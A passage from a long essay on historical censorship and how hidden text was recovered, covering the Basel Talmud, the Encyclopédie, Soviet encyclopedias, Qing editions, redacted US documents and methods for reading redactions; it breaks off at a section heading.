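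Few people noticed Bowdler's edition until 1821, when *Blackwood's Magazine* mocked it as "prudery in pasteboard" and Francis Jeffrey defended it in the *Edinburgh Review*. First Things' *Bowdlerized Shakespeare* reprints Jeffrey's argument. He asked his readers to remember what happened when a father reading to his children, or a gentleman reading to a lady, noticed an indecent line too late to avoid it. Jeffrey argued that nobody can invent a natural paraphrase on the spot, that a clumsy one only draws attention to the embarrassment, and that Bowdler had spared readers this problem by dealing with such lines in advance.

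This is a good defence of the book as a script for reading aloud. Families who used it could still buy the full plays, and some children would probably have heard no Shakespeare without it. It met a real demand, going through fifty editions by 1900 according to Senate House Library. The sales don't show how many buyers would otherwise have read the full text and how many would have gone without Shakespeare.

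Jeffrey then went further than the first part of his argument supports. He thought that lines unfit for company could give little pleasure in private either, and that printers should stop printing them. Bowdler's own advice about *Othello* is the best reply, since he expected the full play to delight and instruct anyone who read it alone. Printers ignored Jeffrey. The complete plays stayed in circulation throughout, so any reader could compare the two versions and find what had been cut.

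### The Basel Talmud

Uncut copies of the Talmud became scarce in Italy after the pope ordered the book burned in 1553. Fires in Rome, Venice and other cities destroyed so many copies that some leading rabbis had none to consult when they ruled on disputes. In 1564 the Church allowed new editions if printers left the name "Talmud" off the title page and removed whatever was hostile to Christianity.

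In 1578, Ambrosius Froben of Basel and his Jewish partner Simon Günzburg signed a contract to print 1,100 copies of a censored Talmud. Marco Marino, a Catholic censor in Italy, marked up an earlier Venetian edition and sent it to Basel. The rabbis of Mantua consented because copies were so scarce and because they understood that the censor would leave passages of religious law alone. But the Basel edition left out *Avodah Zarah*, the volume on dealings with idol worshippers, which is full of law. A printer in Kraków produced the missing volume in 1580 for owners to bind in with the rest.

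Among other changes to the remaining tractates, Marino added Christian doctrine, which Langenegger calls unique in the history of censorship. For instance, the rabbis taught that the wicked spend twelve months in hell, and the Basel text adds that the truly wicked and idolaters suffer there forever. These additions appear mainly in the tractates that Froben printed first, probably because Jewish protests stopped them.

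Marino also replaced words, sometimes at the cost of the meaning. In one story a Roman pushes Rabbi Eleazar out of a privy, and a snake then kills the Roman. Eleazar quotes a verse from Isaiah in which God promises to "give a man for thee", and applies it to the Roman by reading *adam*, the word for man, as *edom*, the rabbis' name for Rome. Marino changed *edom* to "Persian". Heller points out in *Who can discern his errors?* that this destroys the pun and leaves the passage meaningless. In another passage Eleazar taught that a man without a wife is not a proper man, an awkward opinion for a Church with celibate priests. The censored text applies this only to an unmarried Jew, but the proof that follows, from the creation of Adam, concerns all human beings and so no longer fits the statement.

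Large cuts were easier to see. Censors removed nearly all of page 38a of the tractate *Bava Kamma*, which deals with money disputes between Jews and non-Jews. An edition printed at Frankfurt an der Oder in 1697–99 left large blank spaces there. The historian Abraham Karp, whom Heller cites, thought that printers did this partly so that readers could write in what the printers did not dare to print. By the Frankfurt edition of 1734–39, printers had closed the gaps, and nothing on the page showed that text was missing. Officials in the Russian Empire later prohibited blank spaces in the Vilna edition of 1835 to make the omissions less obvious.

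The changes that were hardest to notice lasted longest. Later printers removed most of Marino's theological notes, which were easy to recognise as additions. They have also restored the missing text of *Bava Kamma* 38a in current editions. Zilberberg, in *Woe Is Unto Whom?*, argues that substituted words did more harm because printers found them harder to spot. Printers also had a reason not to look hard for them, since a text that had already satisfied the censors was safer to reprint. The Basel edition also had merits, including several hundred corrected Bible references. It became the basis for later editions, and generations of Jews studied from its wording.

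### Explanations for words that were never there

In *Berakhot* 3a, at the start of the Talmud, a rabbi teaches that God roars like a lion and mourns in each of the night's three watches. The manuscripts read "Woe is me, for I destroyed my Temple", or "Woe, for I destroyed my Temple". In the Basel edition, God's lament for his own act becomes a rebuke to the Jews: "Woe to the children, because of whose sins I destroyed my Temple".

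Marino left no explanation. Some scholars think he disliked the picture of God with human feelings, but Zilberberg objects that the censors left alone passages in the same chapter that describe God praying and wearing phylacteries (small boxes of scripture that Jewish men strap on for prayer). He suggests instead that the passage conflicted with the Church's teaching that it had replaced the Jews as God's people, which made it hard to accept that God might mourn over their exile. A later handbook for censors supports his view, because it orders the removal of any passage in which God grieves over Israel's loss. Still, the Basel press printed a similar passage in *Hagigah* 5b unchanged, so the censors either applied their rule carelessly or had a different one.

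The altered sentence passed into the Vilna edition of the 1880s, which became the standard Talmud. More than a century later, editors of the English Schottenstein edition translated it as it stood. They treated the phrase as the wisdom of the rabbis, although it had entered the text through a Catholic censor. In a note on its lesson, they wrote that the Temple still lies in ruins because the Jews have failed to repent, and that God longs for them to do so.

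Their mistake is easier to understand because the censor's version resembled an older Jewish reading of the passage. Two medieval commentators, whose copies lacked the word "me", had thought that the woe fell on the wicked instead of on God. The censor's version therefore did not look out of place, whereas a substitution that made no sense, like the "Persian" in the story of the privy, could make an attentive reader suspicious.

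Something similar happened in *Avodah Zarah* 6a, although Marino can't have been responsible, as the Basel edition omitted that tractate. Rabbi Ishmael held that Jews should not do business with idolaters on a festival or in the three days before or after it. If a people had a festival every Sunday, the ban would cover the whole week. In a fourteenth-century manuscript now in Paris, Rabbi Samuel concludes that Ishmael's rule always forbids trade with Christians.

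A censor removed the word for Christians from a Talmudic ruling about Sunday, so the standard text no longer names the people who celebrate the day. The Schottenstein translation identifies them as "Babylonian pagans who observe a sun-worshipping festival every Sunday". The blog Talmudology, which compares the translation with a manuscript, presents this as a plain error. Readers can refute it only with a copy that contains the missing word, because the ruling's arithmetic works equally well for any people with a weekly festival.

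The sun-worshippers have a medieval precedent. Around 1300 Menachem Meiri, a rabbi in southern France, argued that *notzrim*, the ordinary Hebrew word for Christians, meant a Babylonian people in this passage, so the ruling did not apply to Christians. Meiri's readers could see the word he was interpreting and decide whether to believe him, but the translation gave only the interpretation, so its readers had no reason to suspect that a simpler one existed.

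### Recovery without restoration

Scholars recovered most of what the Talmud's censors had removed. Manuscripts were the best source, though some of these had been censored too. In a manuscript now in Florence, someone tried to delete God's lament from *Berakhot* 3a, apparently in 1472, and a later scribe seems to have written it back in. Early printed editions preserved much of the removed text, and a few later printers risked using them. Immanuel Benveniste of Amsterdam restored many passages in his edition of 1644–47.

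Others published works that served the opposite purpose to the expurgatory indexes, by helping readers restore the censored text. In 1742 the German scholar Christian Schöttgen published a collection of the censored passages, which readers could have used to repair a good part of a Basel-type Talmud. In the nineteenth century Raphael Rabbinovicz compiled *Dikdukei Soferim*, a large collection of variant readings from manuscripts and early editions. It identifies the sentence in *Berakhot* as a change made in Basel.

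Yet the standard text changed very slowly. Langenegger reports that the reconstruction of the original took until almost 1900, despite Schöttgen's early start. *Dikdukei Soferim* had already been in print for over a century when the Schottenstein editors wrote their note on *Berakhot*. The correct reading was available, but nothing on the page in front of them indicated a need to check. The Hebrew version of the same translation later gave the original wording, and the recent Koren edition prints the word "Christian" in *Avodah Zarah*.

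Some passages have not been restored even though scholars know exactly what they contained. The Talmud tractates *Shabbat* and *Sanhedrin* mention Ben Satda, a man hanged on the eve of Passover whom many readers have taken to be Jesus. Bomberg and Benveniste printed the lines in full, but Heller found that most modern editions still omit them.

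## Censored encyclopedias and other reference works

Someone who looks up a name or a date in an encyclopedia usually wants a quick answer and doesn't check it against a second source. Compilers of later reference works copy from earlier ones, and language models now learn from online encyclopedias, including censored ones. A censor's change to one entry can therefore mislead many people who have never seen that entry.

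### Le Breton's changes to the *Encyclopédie*

The philosopher Denis Diderot and the mathematician Jean d'Alembert published the first volume of the *Encyclopédie* in Paris in 1751. It eventually had about 74,000 articles, and the editors used some of them to question the teachings of the Church and, more cautiously, the authority of the king. Their chief publisher, André-François Le Breton, was one of the king's official printers. He had first planned to translate an English encyclopedia and had expected a safer book.

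In 1759 the Paris high court and the royal government condemned the *Encyclopédie*. The publishers lost their licence and faced refunding 72 livres to each of about 4,000 subscribers. Sympathetic ministers rescued them on condition that they print the last ten volumes of text in secret and release them all together. Kafker and Loveland (2016), in *André-François Le Breton, initiateur et libraire en chef de l'Encyclopédie*, point out that this arrangement increased Le Breton's risk. The work no longer officially existed, so no royal censor read the new volumes, and Le Breton would have had no approval to show if anyone complained.

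Le Breton and an associate, Louis-Claude Brullé, did the censoring themselves. They took proofs that Diderot had already approved and cut or softened statements about religion and politics. Diderot's daughter wrote that Le Breton feared the Bastille more than lightning. The police did jail him for a week in 1766, because he sent copies to people at court after they had asked him to wait. He was allowed a servant, books and writing materials in jail.

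Diderot suspected tampering before he could prove it, and on the proofs of the article "Menace" he wrote a note begging that nobody touch it. In 1764 he read one of his long articles on philosophy in print, probably "Sarrasins", on the thought of the Arabs, and realised that Le Breton had cut it. He sent Le Breton a furious letter accusing him of secretly mutilating ten volumes. He wanted the proofs so that he could copy out the missing passages by hand, but added that he expected nothing fair or honest from Le Breton.

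Le Breton seems to have kept the proofs for himself. In 1933 Douglas Gordon, an American book collector, bought a set of the *Encyclopédie* with an extra volume, which contained 284 pages of corrected proofs from 46 articles. German booksellers had acquired the set from the Soviet government. The extra volume also holds papers from a subscriber's lawsuit against the publishers, which is one reason many people think it belonged to Le Breton, according to *The "18th" Volume* by ARTFL, a project at the University of Chicago. ARTFL has put the proofs online, with deleted words in red and inserted ones underlined.

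The biographer Arthur Wilson counted about 12,800 words that Le Breton had changed, added or removed, as Selbst reports in *18th Volume*. The three texts Le Breton suppressed completely were an article on tolerance, another on the sects of Christianity, and a section on scholastic theology. Diderot or his most prolific contributor, Louis de Jaucourt, wrote nearly all the affected articles.

Many of the censored entries listed in ARTFL's *Censored Articles* are predictable, such as those on papal power, oppression and sovereignty, but others are surprising, such as those on peacocks, vomiting and the Spanish city of Tarragona. Le Breton had good reason to read the minor entries closely. In an earlier volume, Diderot had used an article on a mythical plant that grew lambs to argue that people should doubt any marvel with only a few witnesses. Few readers would have missed the reference to miracles.

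The changes average about 45 words per page of proofs, but Le Breton censored some articles much more heavily than others. In "Machiavélisme", Diderot reported Machiavelli's remark that he would rather be in hell with Socrates and Alcibiades than in heaven with the dull founders of Christianity. Le Breton removed only the word *plats*, "dull". This softened the insult slightly, but readers could still see the joke and Diderot's evident sympathy with it.

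Kafker and Loveland think that Le Breton probably did his worst damage to "Pyrrhonienne", an article on the philosophy of the ancient sceptics. They describe Diderot's version as a manifesto for tolerance and freedom. The 284 pages make up about 3% of the roughly 9,000 pages of articles in the last ten volumes. But tolerance and scepticism were central to Diderot's aims for the work, so the percentage is as poor a guide to the harm as it was for the Bowdlers' Shakespeare.

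Le Breton may also have changed articles whose proofs are missing from the volume. Selbst argues that the 46 articles could be the full extent of the censorship, because the page numbers and column lengths, which a late change could disturb, are regular through most of the work. In one exception, two pages in volume 5 are both numbered 633, perhaps because Le Breton added his own article on printing ink at the last minute. But small changes, or larger ones made before the printers fixed the layout, could have left the pages regular. Diderot also accused Le Breton and Brullé of disfiguring his article "Intendant", which is not among the proofs. The 46 articles are therefore best treated as a minimum.

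Scholars knew about the censorship long before 1933 from Diderot's letter, his daughter's memoirs and the letters of his friend Friedrich Grimm, who complained that the publisher had left the work in mutilated fragments. None of these sources listed the changes. Readers could check an expurgated *Decameron* against older copies, but Le Breton had altered these volumes before any were sold. Publishers elsewhere who reprinted the last volumes had only his text to copy.

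### Cross-references

Official censors had read the earlier volumes, and the editors had used cross-references to get ideas past them. Curran (2019) reports in *How Diderot's Encyclopedia Challenged the King* that about 23,000 articles contained cross-references, nearly 62,000 in all. Diderot explained one use of them in the article "Encyclopédie" (volume 5, 1755). He wrote that when an absurd belief commanded respect, the article about it should treat it respectfully but refer readers to other articles that gave them grounds to reject it.

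The article on the Cordeliers, a branch of the Franciscans, praised them for their sobriety and piety. It then referred readers to "Hood", where Diderot told an invented story about friars who fought for more than a century over whether their hoods should be wide or narrow. The article on cannibals had cross-references to "Altar", "Communion" and "Eucharist". Readers who followed them could compare for themselves cannibalism and the sacrament in which Christians eat the body of Christ.

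Neither article had to contain the comparison, so a censor who checked each one separately might find nothing to remove. A filter that scores each document in a training corpus separately could miss such a comparison for the same reason. But the method worked only if readers followed the references, and Diderot had described it in print, so censors could learn of it.

Cross-references also couldn't make up for everything the editors left out. The editors commissioned orthodox articles on many sensitive subjects, and Curran notes that Diderot decided against any article on materialism, the view that everything is physical. Gordon's proofs can't show this kind of omission, because Le Breton had no text to cut.

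### The Beria pages

Volume 5 of the second edition of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* went to press in September 1950. It included an article on Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, with a portrait. Stalin died in March 1953. By the end of the year his successors had arrested Beria and had him shot, but subscribers already owned the volume.

The publisher's note to subscribers is the best evidence of what happened next. Time magazine quoted it a week after it arrived, and iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial* gives a fuller translation. The publisher "recommends" that subscribers use scissors or a razor blade to cut out pages 21 to 24 of volume 5 and the portrait between pages 22 and 23, leaving a margin on which to paste the enclosed new pages.

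Later versions of the story differ from the note. Brumberg, who edited a US government journal on communism, put the pages in volume 2 and said the replacement article was about the Bering Strait. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *When Facts Become Fiction* also named the strait and said the authorities had "ordered" owners to make the change. The note does not use that word, though a recommendation from a Soviet state publisher may have felt like an order. TheArticle's *The importance of being Bering* gives Bering 20 pages of the encyclopedia, but the note concerned only four pages and a portrait. According to the website Hidabroot, special teams went from house to house to tear out the entry, which would have made the instructions to subscribers unnecessary.

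The editors had few ways to hide the gap because they had to fill pages 21 to 24 with subjects alphabetically close to Beria's name. Subscribers already had the rest of the volume, so its page numbers couldn't change. According to iBookBinding, the editors expanded the entry on the Bering Sea about tenfold and added at least four photographs. Even a reader who never saw the note might have wondered why the sea got so much space, and would have found the pasted edge of the new pages beside it.

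Copies with the Beria article still exist, and collectors look for them. Some owners must therefore have ignored the advice or never received it. Finding out what share of subscribers obeyed would take a census like Gingerich's.

### Soviet changes without a note

In 1941 the publishers of the *Small Soviet Encyclopedia* replaced its entry on Franklin Roosevelt without telling anyone. Volume 9 went to press on 28 March with an article that called him a spokesman of the American bourgeoisie. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June, before the printers had finished the planned 90,000 copies, and the United States soon became an ally. Brumberg found that other copies of the volume call Roosevelt an outstanding American statesman. The binders had inserted new pages on noticeably browner paper.

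Readers with one copy might have noticed the paper, but they would have needed a second to find out what had changed. As a government editor during the Cold War, Brumberg had reason to make Soviet publishing look bad. His claim about Roosevelt is easier to trust than his account of the Beria pages because he could compare two printed versions of the Roosevelt entry.

A publisher preparing a new edition can leave material out without replacing pages. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia* (1982) reported that the latest official encyclopedia didn't mention the mass purges, although the Soviet leadership had denounced them in 1956. This was probably a shorter work than the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, since the third and last edition of that was complete by 1978. The editors could typeset the whole book from scratch, without an oversized entry or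 pasted-in page to fill a gap, so readers would notice the omission only if they already knew about the purges.

By 1991 the encyclopedia's editors were free to restore such subjects but often did not know what to write. Andrei Zaitsev, who ran the history department, told the Los Angeles Times that historians didn't know what was true either, and that he sometimes could not find anyone able to write an entry. The editors lacked basic facts, such as the true figures for the collectivisation of farms. Restoring an old article would not have helped, because earlier editors had worked under party control too.

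### The emperor's library

In 1772, the Qianlong Emperor of China began assembling a library called the *Siku quanshu*, or *Complete Library in Four Sections*. More than 3,800 scholars worked on it until 1783. Bai, Jia and Yang (2024) report in *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship* that the scholars copied about 3,500 works in full and indexed about 6,700 more. The government banned about 3,100 others.

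The Qing emperors were Manchus, a minority ruling a mostly Han Chinese population, and they worried about books that questioned their right to rule. Their earlier attempts at control had been much less thorough. *The Formation and Evolution of Book Censorship in the Qing Dynasty* (Wang, 2024) describes a 1652 edict that threatened publishers of frivolous or pornographic works with severe punishment. The edict named no titles and specified no penalty, and no large-scale ban seems to have followed.

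For the library project, local officials collected books from families and sent them to a central office, where editors classified them and decided which to ban. The number of books officials confiscated could affect their chances of promotion, so they often searched for more than the lists required. *Record of the Northern Expedition* was banned because it described battles against Qing troops. Only some of the banned works survive.

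The government kept lists of the banned books, which historians can still consult, though they suspect that some titles are missing. Changes inside the approved books are harder to trace. The best-studied example is the *Old History of the Five Dynasties*, an official history that Song dynasty scholars completed in the 970s. It covers 907 to 960, when five short-lived dynasties ruled northern China. Three of these had rulers from the Shatuo, a Turkic people, and all had to deal with the Kitan, a powerful people to the north.

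Scholars had largely stopped using the book by the thirteenth century, and the Qing editors had no complete copy. One of them, Shao Jinhan, rebuilt it mainly from passages in the *Yongle* encyclopedia, a huge compilation from the early fifteenth century. The library's editors estimated that these passages made up eight or nine tenths of the original.

The Qing editors also changed some words. Barenghi (2014), in *Historiography and Narratives of the Later Tang (923-936) and Later Jin (936-947)*, explains that the Song text called northern peoples *lu*, a derogatory term. The editors replaced it with "Kitan", "Shatuo", "enemy" or "tribe", or with the name of a region, presumably because the Manchus were themselves a northern people.

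The new words hid from historians how contemptuously the Song writers viewed their neighbours. They also made the text look more precise than it had been, because the Song writers had used the same insult for the Shatuo, the Kitan and others. An editor who replaced the insult with "Kitan" had decided which people the passage was about, and readers could not tell that this was an eighteenth-century editor's opinion.

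In 1937 the historian Chen Yuan published a study listing every place where he found that the Qing editors had replaced one of these terms. He had no original to collate with their edition, so he compared it with other works that preserved the same passages. A single difference between two texts could be a copyist's slip, but deliberate editing is a much better explanation when neutral words repeatedly replace insulting ones. Chen Shangjun's 2005 edition records the changes in its notes.

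Recovering the rest of the lost history is more difficult. Chen Yuan hoped to produce a better edition but never finished it. His grandson Chen Zhichao took up the work and published a version in 2021 that is nearly three times as long as the Qing one, according to *Scholars reconstruct lost history of turbulent Five Dynasties* (Wang, 2026). Chen Zhichao's team drew on the *Zizhi tongjian*, an eleventh-century chronicle, reasoning that its chapters on the period were based on the lost book. It then rewrote the new material in the style of an official history.

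Barenghi, however, concludes that the chronicle's main sources for these years were tenth-century court records, which the *Old History*'s writers had also used. A passage in the chronicle might therefore come directly from those records and never have appeared in the *Old History*. The longer edition brings together more evidence about the period, but some of its sentences, like the Qing editors' substitutions, may not have been in the original text.

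### Why the silent changes lasted longer

To undo a cut, someone has to suspect it and then find another text for comparison. Soviet subscribers knew about the cut from the start and had the original text, because the publisher told them which pages to remove while they still had the Beria article. Diderot knew that Le Breton had altered his work, but Le Breton had the proofs, and Gordon bought them 167 years after the last volumes were released. The texts that Chen Yuan needed for the *Old History* already existed, but the Qing edition read smoothly, so readers had little reason to consult them. His study appeared about a century and a half after the library was completed.

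Access to an uncut copy may explain this difference better than the visibility of the gap. Le Breton made his changes before publication, whereas the Soviet publisher acted after thousands of people had the uncut volume. The Roosevelt entry helps to separate the two explanations, because the publishers replaced it silently but some copies of the first version had already left the press. Brumberg could therefore expose the change by comparing the two versions.

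Three groups of books from different countries are too few to settle the question, and historians know only about the silent changes that someone eventually found. Others may still be in reference works that people trust, which would mean silent changes last even longer than these examples suggest. But editors may also have quietly corrected many of them within a few years, and historians would have had little reason to write about those. The evidence from the *Encyclopédie* survived partly by luck. If Le Breton had burned his proofs, scholars would still have Diderot's complaint but might never have learned that "Machiavélisme" lost one word and "Pyrrhonienne" lost much of its argument.

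## Redacted archives and secrets inferred from silence

Le Breton's proofs survived by luck, but governments usually keep the full text of the documents they redact. An agency may release a file with passages blacked out and publish the rest decades later, or two offices may review the same document separately and hide different parts of it. Historians can then compare the versions and read what officials thought too sensitive for the public.

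### Documents released twice

The National Security Archive (2019) is a private research group in Washington that requests and publishes US government records. It has collected hundreds of cases in which reviewers blacked out text the government had already released, or hid entirely different parts of the same document at different times. In 1999, for instance, the government released a complete intelligence sketch of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. Four years later, reviewers cut several details from it, including his fondness for pisco sours.

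Two redacted versions of the same document form a natural experiment, because any difference between them must come from the reviewer, the rules or the date. A US memo on whether the mass killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide exists in four versions.

| Release | Doubts about the size of the death toll | Final paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Released | Released |
| 2003 | Released | Hidden, for national security |
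| 2007 | Hidden, as internal advice | Released |
| 2012 | Released | Hidden, for national security |

The full text had been available since 2001, so the later cuts could not have kept anything secret. Although both worked for the State Department, the 2003 and 2007 reviewers each released the text that the other withheld.

An e-mail from 1987 comes closer to a controlled test, because one person reviewed it twice. *Dubious Secrets* (Richelson, Burr and Blanton, 2003) describes how David Van Tassell, of the National Security Council staff, released two versions in June 1994 and hid almost completely different words in each. A change of agency or government policy can't explain the difference. Only three lines were missing from both versions, so anyone with the two copies could read nearly everything. When the Archive pointed out the discrepancy, Van Tassell released the whole message, which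 recorded an awkward discussion about other countries passing arms to Iraq.

Reviewers make some redactions more from habit than judgement. Richelson and colleagues use the term "classification icons" for subjects that reviewers hide automatically, such as where the United States once kept nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly proposed that the Americans remove their missiles from Turkey. The State Department printed his full message in 1996, but Defense Department reviewers blacked out the missiles' location in a version released in 2009. Unredacted (2014), the Archive's blog, shows a page from another document that the government released three times between about 1990 and 2014, with Defense Department redactions in the newest version.

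Readers can sometimes fill such gaps without a second copy. A reviewer of a US Pacific Command history redacted its account of how the People's Republic of China replaced the Republic of China at the United Nations in 1971. The reviewer removed the names of both governments and the UN Security Council, but anyone who knew the event could put them back.

Cuts can also change the meaning of what remains. In January 1984 the CIA wrote a report on death squads in El Salvador, and in 1987 it released a heavily redacted copy to the journalist Raymond Bonner. The redactions left little except statements that death threats against Salvadoran leaders were common and that the country's military leaders had promised to punish offenders. In the fuller version, which the Clinton administration released in 1993, the CIA wrote that the authorities had taken only cosmetic action because they feared confronting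 the far right.

Bonner could see that most of the report was missing, but the surviving sentences still supported the opposite of the CIA's conclusion. Richelson and colleagues think the agency wanted to protect the Reagan administration, which was asking Congress for military aid to El Salvador. That fits the timing, although comparing the two versions can show only the effect of the cuts and can't establish the reason for them.

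In 2010 the Pentagon bought and destroyed most of the first printing of *Operation Dark Heart*, an intelligence officer's memoir of Afghanistan, but some copies had already gone out, so the two printings could be compared. The Federation of American Scientists listed what the second printing blacked out. The most frequent redaction was the author's cover name, and another was the remark that "Guys on phones were always great sources of intel". The second printing also changed "Task Force 121" to "Task Force 1099", which readers could not have noticed without the first printing.

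The Archive picks its examples partly because they are absurd, and it regularly sues the government for records. Its collection proves that reviewers disagree but can't show how often. An audit can measure how often reviewers make one kind of mistake. In December 2005 the historian Matthew Aid found that documents he had copied years earlier at the National Archives, the government's repository, were no longer there. Reason's *Open Secrets* reports that the National Archives then examined the withdrawal of more than 25,000 public documents since 1995, and that the auditors judged 24% of the decisions clearly wrong. The precision of the withdrawals was therefore at most 76%, even by the government's own standard for secrecy.

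### Patterns across thousands of documents

Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, founded History Lab to study declassified records by computer. History Lab's *How The Declassification Engine Caught America's Most Redacted* describes a search through more than 117,000 documents, some of which the government had released in both redacted and full versions. Sasha Rush, then a doctoral student, wrote a program that matched the versions and found over 5,000 examples of text redacted in one version but not in another.

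History Lab looked for names that were unusually frequent in the hidden text from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency (1953–61). Its published scores fit the formula log₁₀(*p*/*q*), where *p* is a name's frequency in all the documents and *q* is its frequency in the hidden text. Its description of the method instead divides one logarithm by another, which doesn't match the scores. A score of −1 means that a name was ten times as frequent in the hidden text as in all the documents. İsmet İnönü, a former president of Turkey, ranked first with −1.74, or about 55 times as frequent. Patrice Lumumba, the first prime minister of Congo, scored −1.17, or about 15 times.

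These ratios are based on small counts. İnönü's name appears 32 times in the documents and only five times in the hidden text, so one or two memos could have given him the highest ratio. A reviewer may also have hidden a passage for a reason other than the name in it. One mention of İnönü is in a warning that Turkey's military leaders might intervene in politics, which would have been sensitive whoever it named.

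A more serious problem is that the program can read only hidden text that somebody later released. Names that every reviewer still hides can't appear in the ranking, so it probably leaves out the most sensitive ones. The Cipher Brief's *BOOK REVIEW* of Connelly's book on the project complains that readers can't easily check the data work behind its political conclusions. The web page with the name counts is easier to check, because it prints enough figures to show the ranking's weakness.

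Connelly's group also tested whether a program could predict what officials would classify. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) describes classifiers trained on nearly a million State Department cables from 1973 to 1978. The classifiers used the text, sender, recipient, subject and similar details of each cable. They identified 90% of the classified cables and wrongly flagged fewer than 11% of the others. Cables on military matters and international negotiations were the most likely to be secret.

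Officials' decisions therefore followed a pattern, even though reviewers disagreed about particular words in the Archive's pairs. The two findings are compatible because diplomats marked whole cables when they sent them and could decide by topic, whereas a declassification reviewer decades later has to choose among sentences. Souza and colleagues point out that nobody had yet run a controlled experiment on how much officials agree about what should be secret.

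For 128,026 of the cables, which archivists had meant to preserve as historically significant, the sender, date and subject survive but the message does not. The National Archives says that the State Department lost some of the messages while moving data between computer systems and deliberately deleted others. The surviving details help distinguish these cables from another 410,539 that the government withdrew from release. Of the withdrawn cables, 5.2% had been secret, close to the 5.3% of released cables, because reviewers often withheld records to protect personal information. The cables with missing text had a distinctly different pattern of secrecy, which random computer faults would be unlikely to produce.

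A researcher used to have to visit both archives to find two versions of a document. Connelly told Poynter that his group's software would look for a copy without the redaction, or compare other documents on the same subject to guess at the hidden words. Such guesses need more caution than an unredacted copy, which contains the actual words. History Lab (2025) has since put 18 million pages from 1941 to 2005 into a system that people can question in plain English.

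### Letters under ink

Some redacted documents have no second copy, but the physical page may still hold the hidden words. Queen Marie Antoinette wrote secretly to the Swedish count Axel von Fersen, her close friend and rumoured lover, between June 1791 and August 1792, while revolutionary authorities kept the French royal family under guard in Paris. Someone later covered parts of the correspondence with tight loops of dark ink and added stray characters to make the words harder to read.

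Michelin, Pottier and Andraud (2021), in *2D macro-XRF to reveal redacted sections of French queen Marie-Antoinette secret correspondence*, read the covered passages in eight of the 15 redacted letters. The original ink and the ink covering it were indistinguishable in ordinary light because both were dark and made with iron sulphate. But the sulphate contained impurities such as copper and zinc in amounts that varied from batch to batch. Each element gives off radiation at its own energies under X-rays, so a scanner can map how much of each element is at every point on the page.

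In one letter, the covering ink had a copper-to-iron ratio of about 0.6, and the ink underneath had a ratio of about 0.2. Where the two overlapped, the ratio fell below 0.6, and a map of those points showed the original words. Other pages needed more statistical processing, especially where writing on the back of the sheet showed through. The scanning took 95 days.

The recovered words include "beloved", "tender friend" and "madly". Michelin and colleagues say these words point to a special relationship but don't establish what kind, since people in danger during the Revolution often wrote with unusual intensity. The redacted passages in Fersen's correspondence were mostly affectionate, while much of the political content remained legible.

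The ink analysis also suggested that Fersen himself was probably the censor. Historians had usually suspected his great-nephew, who might have wanted to protect the family's reputation before the letters were published in the nineteenth century. The covering inks matched those that Fersen used for writing in the same months or soon afterwards. In one letter he had written new words above a covered line, in ink of the same composition as the covering. He changed a statement that a letter "made my happiness" to say only that it "reached me". Fersen probably wanted a version he could show to others for political purposes.

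This also explains the seven failures. Fersen's ink stayed much the same from December 1791, so he would have covered his later writing with the same ink, and the layers would have had the same ratios. This explanation assumes that Fersen was the censor, which is fairly convincing because the covering ink matches his on several letters. Most of the correspondence was destroyed, and the researchers suggest that these letters may have survived because of the mystery of the blacked-out lines.

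### The width of a gap

A black bar over printed text shows how long the hidden text is. Letters in most fonts have different widths, so only some words fit a given space. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, note that "martian", "templar" and "mineral" are equally wide in Times New Roman. A reader could not tell from the width which of the three was hidden, but could rule out "cat".

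The best-known attempt to recover a redacted word involved the CIA's *Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US*, a briefing that President George W. Bush received five weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The White House released it in April 2004 with a few words hidden. One sentence said that a member of Egyptian Islamic Jihad, a militant group, had told "an [redacted] service" about a planned attack. David Naccache, a cryptographer, saw the memo on television and asked Claire Whelan, a graduate student at Dublin City University, to work out the missing word.

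*US intelligence exposed as student decodes Iraq memo* (Butler, 2004) reported the result for *Nature*. A dictionary contained 1,530 words of about the right width. A grammar program reduced these to 346, and human readers narrowed them to seven: Ugandan, Ukrainian, Egyptian, uninvited, incursive, indebted and unofficial. Naccache thought "Egyptian" the most likely.

Measurement alone didn't identify the missing word. The White House had said that the redactions protected the names of foreign governments, which left only "Egyptian", "Ugandan" and "Ukrainian" among the seven candidates. The blank follows "an", which careful writers don't use before "Ugandan" or "Ukrainian" because both begin with a "y" sound. Egypt's intelligence service was also an obvious source on an Egyptian group. The guess is strong, but the released memo can't confirm it because the word is still blank there.

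Naccache accepted that the method fails when a redaction covers more than two or three words in a row, because too many combinations fit. One intelligence expert told Butler that rumours about the likely words under a redaction might do as much damage as releasing the real text. If so, a wrong guess could harm people or governments that the document never mentioned.

Bland and colleagues studied PDF files, where tiny differences in the spacing of the visible letters can reveal more than the width of the hidden text alone. In simulations with one common combination of font and word processor, they guessed a hidden surname correctly about 80% of the time by choosing the most common surname that fitted. Without information about how common each name was, the success rate fell to about a third.

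Real documents were much harder. The researchers found 778 vulnerable redactions in three collections of US government records. Two of the collections contained 769 redacted names, and only three of these matched exactly one entry in a list of about seven million possibilities. More than half matched nothing, often because the list lacked that form of the name. Names that did match had a median of 494 matches in one collection and 1,081 in the other. Bland and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way to rule out candidates.

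How well a redaction hides a name depends on what the guesser already knows. Cutting seven million possibilities to 494 is a reduction of about 14,000 to one. If the guesser knew that the hidden person was one of the 535 members of the US Congress, the same reduction would usually leave only the right name. A colleague of the protected person may therefore be able to identify them from a redaction that a stranger could not solve. The safest remedy the researchers describe is to replace the name with meaningless text before making the PDF, so that the spacing never depends on the name.

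They also found 6,541 names in US court files that were meant to be redacted but were still in the documents underneath the black boxes. Two of the 11 redaction tools they tested left the text there in the same way.

### The Epstein files and the *Enola Gay*

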